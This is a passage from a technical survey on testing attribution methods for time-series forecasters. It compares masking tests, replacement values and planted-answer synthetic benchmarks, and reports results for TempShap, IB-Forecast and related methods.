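The score can exceed 1 because some inputs make a forecast worse. In the earlier example with an actual load of 1,150 megawatts, the small forecaster's squared error is 2,500 with all three readings and 16,900 with none. Masking today's 6 p.m. reading raises the error to 10,000, so 48% of the performance remains. Masking yesterday's as well leaves only the misleading 11 p.m. reading and raises the error to 25,600. This is worse than having no readings, so the remaining performance is −60%.

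With one reading masked per step, this order scores 1.00. If the test masks the 11 p.m. reading second instead, the error falls to 4,900 at that step and the score is 0.77. The sign of a TempShap score therefore matters, because it puts the inputs that increase the error last.

The test covered three forecasters, each trained three times on each of three datasets, for 27 runs in total. With the training mean as the replacement value, TempShap's signed ranking beat PAX-TS in 24 runs and masking one cell at a time in 26. When Zhao and colleagues ignored the signs, TempShap beat these methods in only 14 and 16 runs, respectively. With a recurrent network, TempShap scored 1.12 against 0.63 for single-cell masking on climate data, but 0.93 against 0.92 on ETTh1. The 27 runs are not fully independent, because they come from only nine combinations of data and forecaster.

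Zhao and colleagues then repeated the test with the same rankings but a different replacement. Instead of inserting the mean, they estimated each deleted cell from the cells that remained, using the correlations in the training data. This is conditional imputation. The results reversed:

| | Mean replacement | Conditional imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, TempShap with signs | 0.93 | 0.10 |
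| Median score, TempShap without signs | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Median score, masking one cell at a time | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Signed TempShap beats single-cell masking | 26 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| Signed TempShap beats PAX-TS | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Poor imputation explains only part of this. On ETTh1, Zhao and colleagues found that 22 of the 72 sets of deleted cells they checked had estimates worse than the mean. But leaving out ETTh1 worsened TempShap's record against single-cell masking, to 5 wins in 18. They call the dependence on the deletion procedure an open problem.

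All the median scores fell sharply. The top-ranked cells had a large effect when the test replaced them with the mean and almost none when it filled them in from their neighbours. If accuracy had stayed the same until the last deletion, the score would have been 0.13, so a median of 0.10 means that in at least half of the runs, some deletions made the forecast more accurate than it was with the full window. The remaining cells could stand in for the deleted ones, and the filled-in values may also have removed some noise.

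### Tests that share an explainer's replacement value

A masking test has all the weaknesses of masking as an explanation. Replacing values with the mean can create a window unlike any real one, and interpolation can restore the information that masking was supposed to remove. When the test and the explanation method use the same replacement value, they share the same errors, which inflates the method's score.

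The small forecaster's midnight prediction shows how this can decide a comparison. One analyst uses 1,000 megawatts as the replacement for every reading. Another uses the usual load for the hour, 1,180 at 6 p.m. and 710 at 11 p.m. Their scores in megawatts are:

| | Replacement 1,000 | Usual load for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 6 p.m. reading | 50 | 14 |
| Yesterday's 6 p.m. reading | −20 | −2 |
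| 11 p.m. reading | −240 | −8 |

Both explanations are exact, but they rank different readings first, and each does better on a test that uses its own analyst's replacement values. If the test replaces the top reading with 1,000, the forecast moves by 240 megawatts for the first analyst's choice and 50 for the second's. If the test uses the usual loads instead, the forecast moves by 8 and 14 megawatts, respectively.

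All the comparisons above have some version of this problem. In the WinTSR benchmark, the two best methods on both datasets mask single cells, and the test similarly masks groups of cells. IB-Forecast's test defines an absent input the same way the network does. TempShap's main test uses the same replacement value and squared error as its Shapley calculation. Single-cell masking also used both, so this overlap can't explain TempShap's lead over that method, but it may have helped TempShap against PAX-TS, which measures changes in the forecast rather than in its error.

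In *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, masking with the mean of the whole series beat masking with the mean of the window in every case, but this may reflect the test more than the quality of the explanations. The test replaced inputs with random values from the data, which average out close to the mean of the whole series. For a linear forecaster, averaging the forecasts over such draws gives the same result as inserting their mean.

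Testing with several replacement values, including some that none of the methods used, would reveal such dependence. The clearest example is TempShap's reversal, which Zhao and colleagues found when checking their own method.

### A warning from classification

Averages over many windows can also hide cases in which a test doesn't work. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* tested five attribution methods on four classification datasets. Its score is the average difference in the predicted class's probability between masking the most relevant time steps first and masking the least relevant first. A positive score means that masking the top-ranked steps first lowered that probability more.

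On FordA, a two-class dataset, single-input masking had an average score of 0.205 for one network when the test replaced values with zero. The paper subtracts half the difference between the two classes' scores from this average. When the classes are equally large, the result is the lower class's score, which here was about zero. The other class must have scored about 0.41, so the moderately good average came almost entirely from half of the series.

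A likely reason is that the network associates the replacement value with one class. If it classifies a series of zeros as class 0, masking a class 0 series with zeros won't change the prediction, even if the explanation is correct. The replacement strategies with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

Forecasts have no classes, but the same thing can happen when a forecast is already close to the fully masked one. In the earlier example, both forecasts were 1,020 megawatts because today's 6 p.m. reading raised the forecast by 30 and the 11 p.m. reading lowered it by 30. The total shift is zero, so comprehensiveness divided by that shift is undefined. When the total shift is small but not zero, the division can produce very large values. Without the division, unusual windows dominate the average. None of the four forecasting comparisons reports how its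 scores vary with the distance between the original and fully masked forecasts.

### Planting the answer in the data

Researchers can avoid masking in the test by generating series in which they know which inputs determine the outcome. Zheng and colleagues did this with windows of 96 steps and four variables. In one version, a six-step pulse determined part of the future. Another version added a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse as a decoy, and a third used a 24-step trend instead. The table shows the probability that a relevant cell ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

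| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse and decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own mask | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| PatchDecomp's contributions | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Masking one patch at a time | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Dynamask | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

PatchDecomp comes close to IB-Forecast here on the simple pulse, although its masking score was negative on two of the three real datasets. Dynamask also does much better than it did in the masking test. On a measure of precision, IB-Forecast scored only 0.47 for the simple pulse, against 0.76 for PatchDecomp and 0.71 for patch masking, because its mask includes extra patches around the event. The test data suit IB-Forecast, because Zheng and colleagues built each series from a level, a scale, a repeating season and a short deviation,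 the same parts that IB-Forecast separates.

A planted answer describes the data, but the forecaster may have learned something else. With the penalty weight β at 0.02, the setting at which the gates favoured the copy, IB-Forecast's mask scored only between 0.09 and 0.36 on the decoy series. The mask matches the planted answer badly, but it may still describe the forecaster correctly, since the forecasting network did receive the copy. A low score of this kind is evidence that the model chose the wrong inputs, not necessarily that the explanation is unfaithful.

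Tests with planted answers and masking tests can also give conflicting results. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated eight classification datasets in which the two classes had the same type of feature, such as a pulse or a wave, but with a different height or length. They scored three attribution methods both by masking and by how well the methods located the feature. The two scores correlated weakly and often differed on which class had the better explanations. In seven of the eight datasets, the methods located the feature better in the class where it was taller or longer.

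Some of this disagreement may come from the labels. If one class has a 30-step wave and the other a 60-step wave, a network can recognise the shorter one by the absence of a wave in the steps after it ends. Those steps lie outside the region that Baer and colleagues marked as correct, so a faithful explanation that highlights them would score lower.

A trained linear forecaster removes this uncertainty, because its weights show what it learned. But the main attribution methods agree on a linear forecaster when they use the same replacement values. A check like the one Zhao and colleagues ran on DLinear can therefore reveal a faulty implementation, but not which method is more faithful on a nonlinear forecaster.
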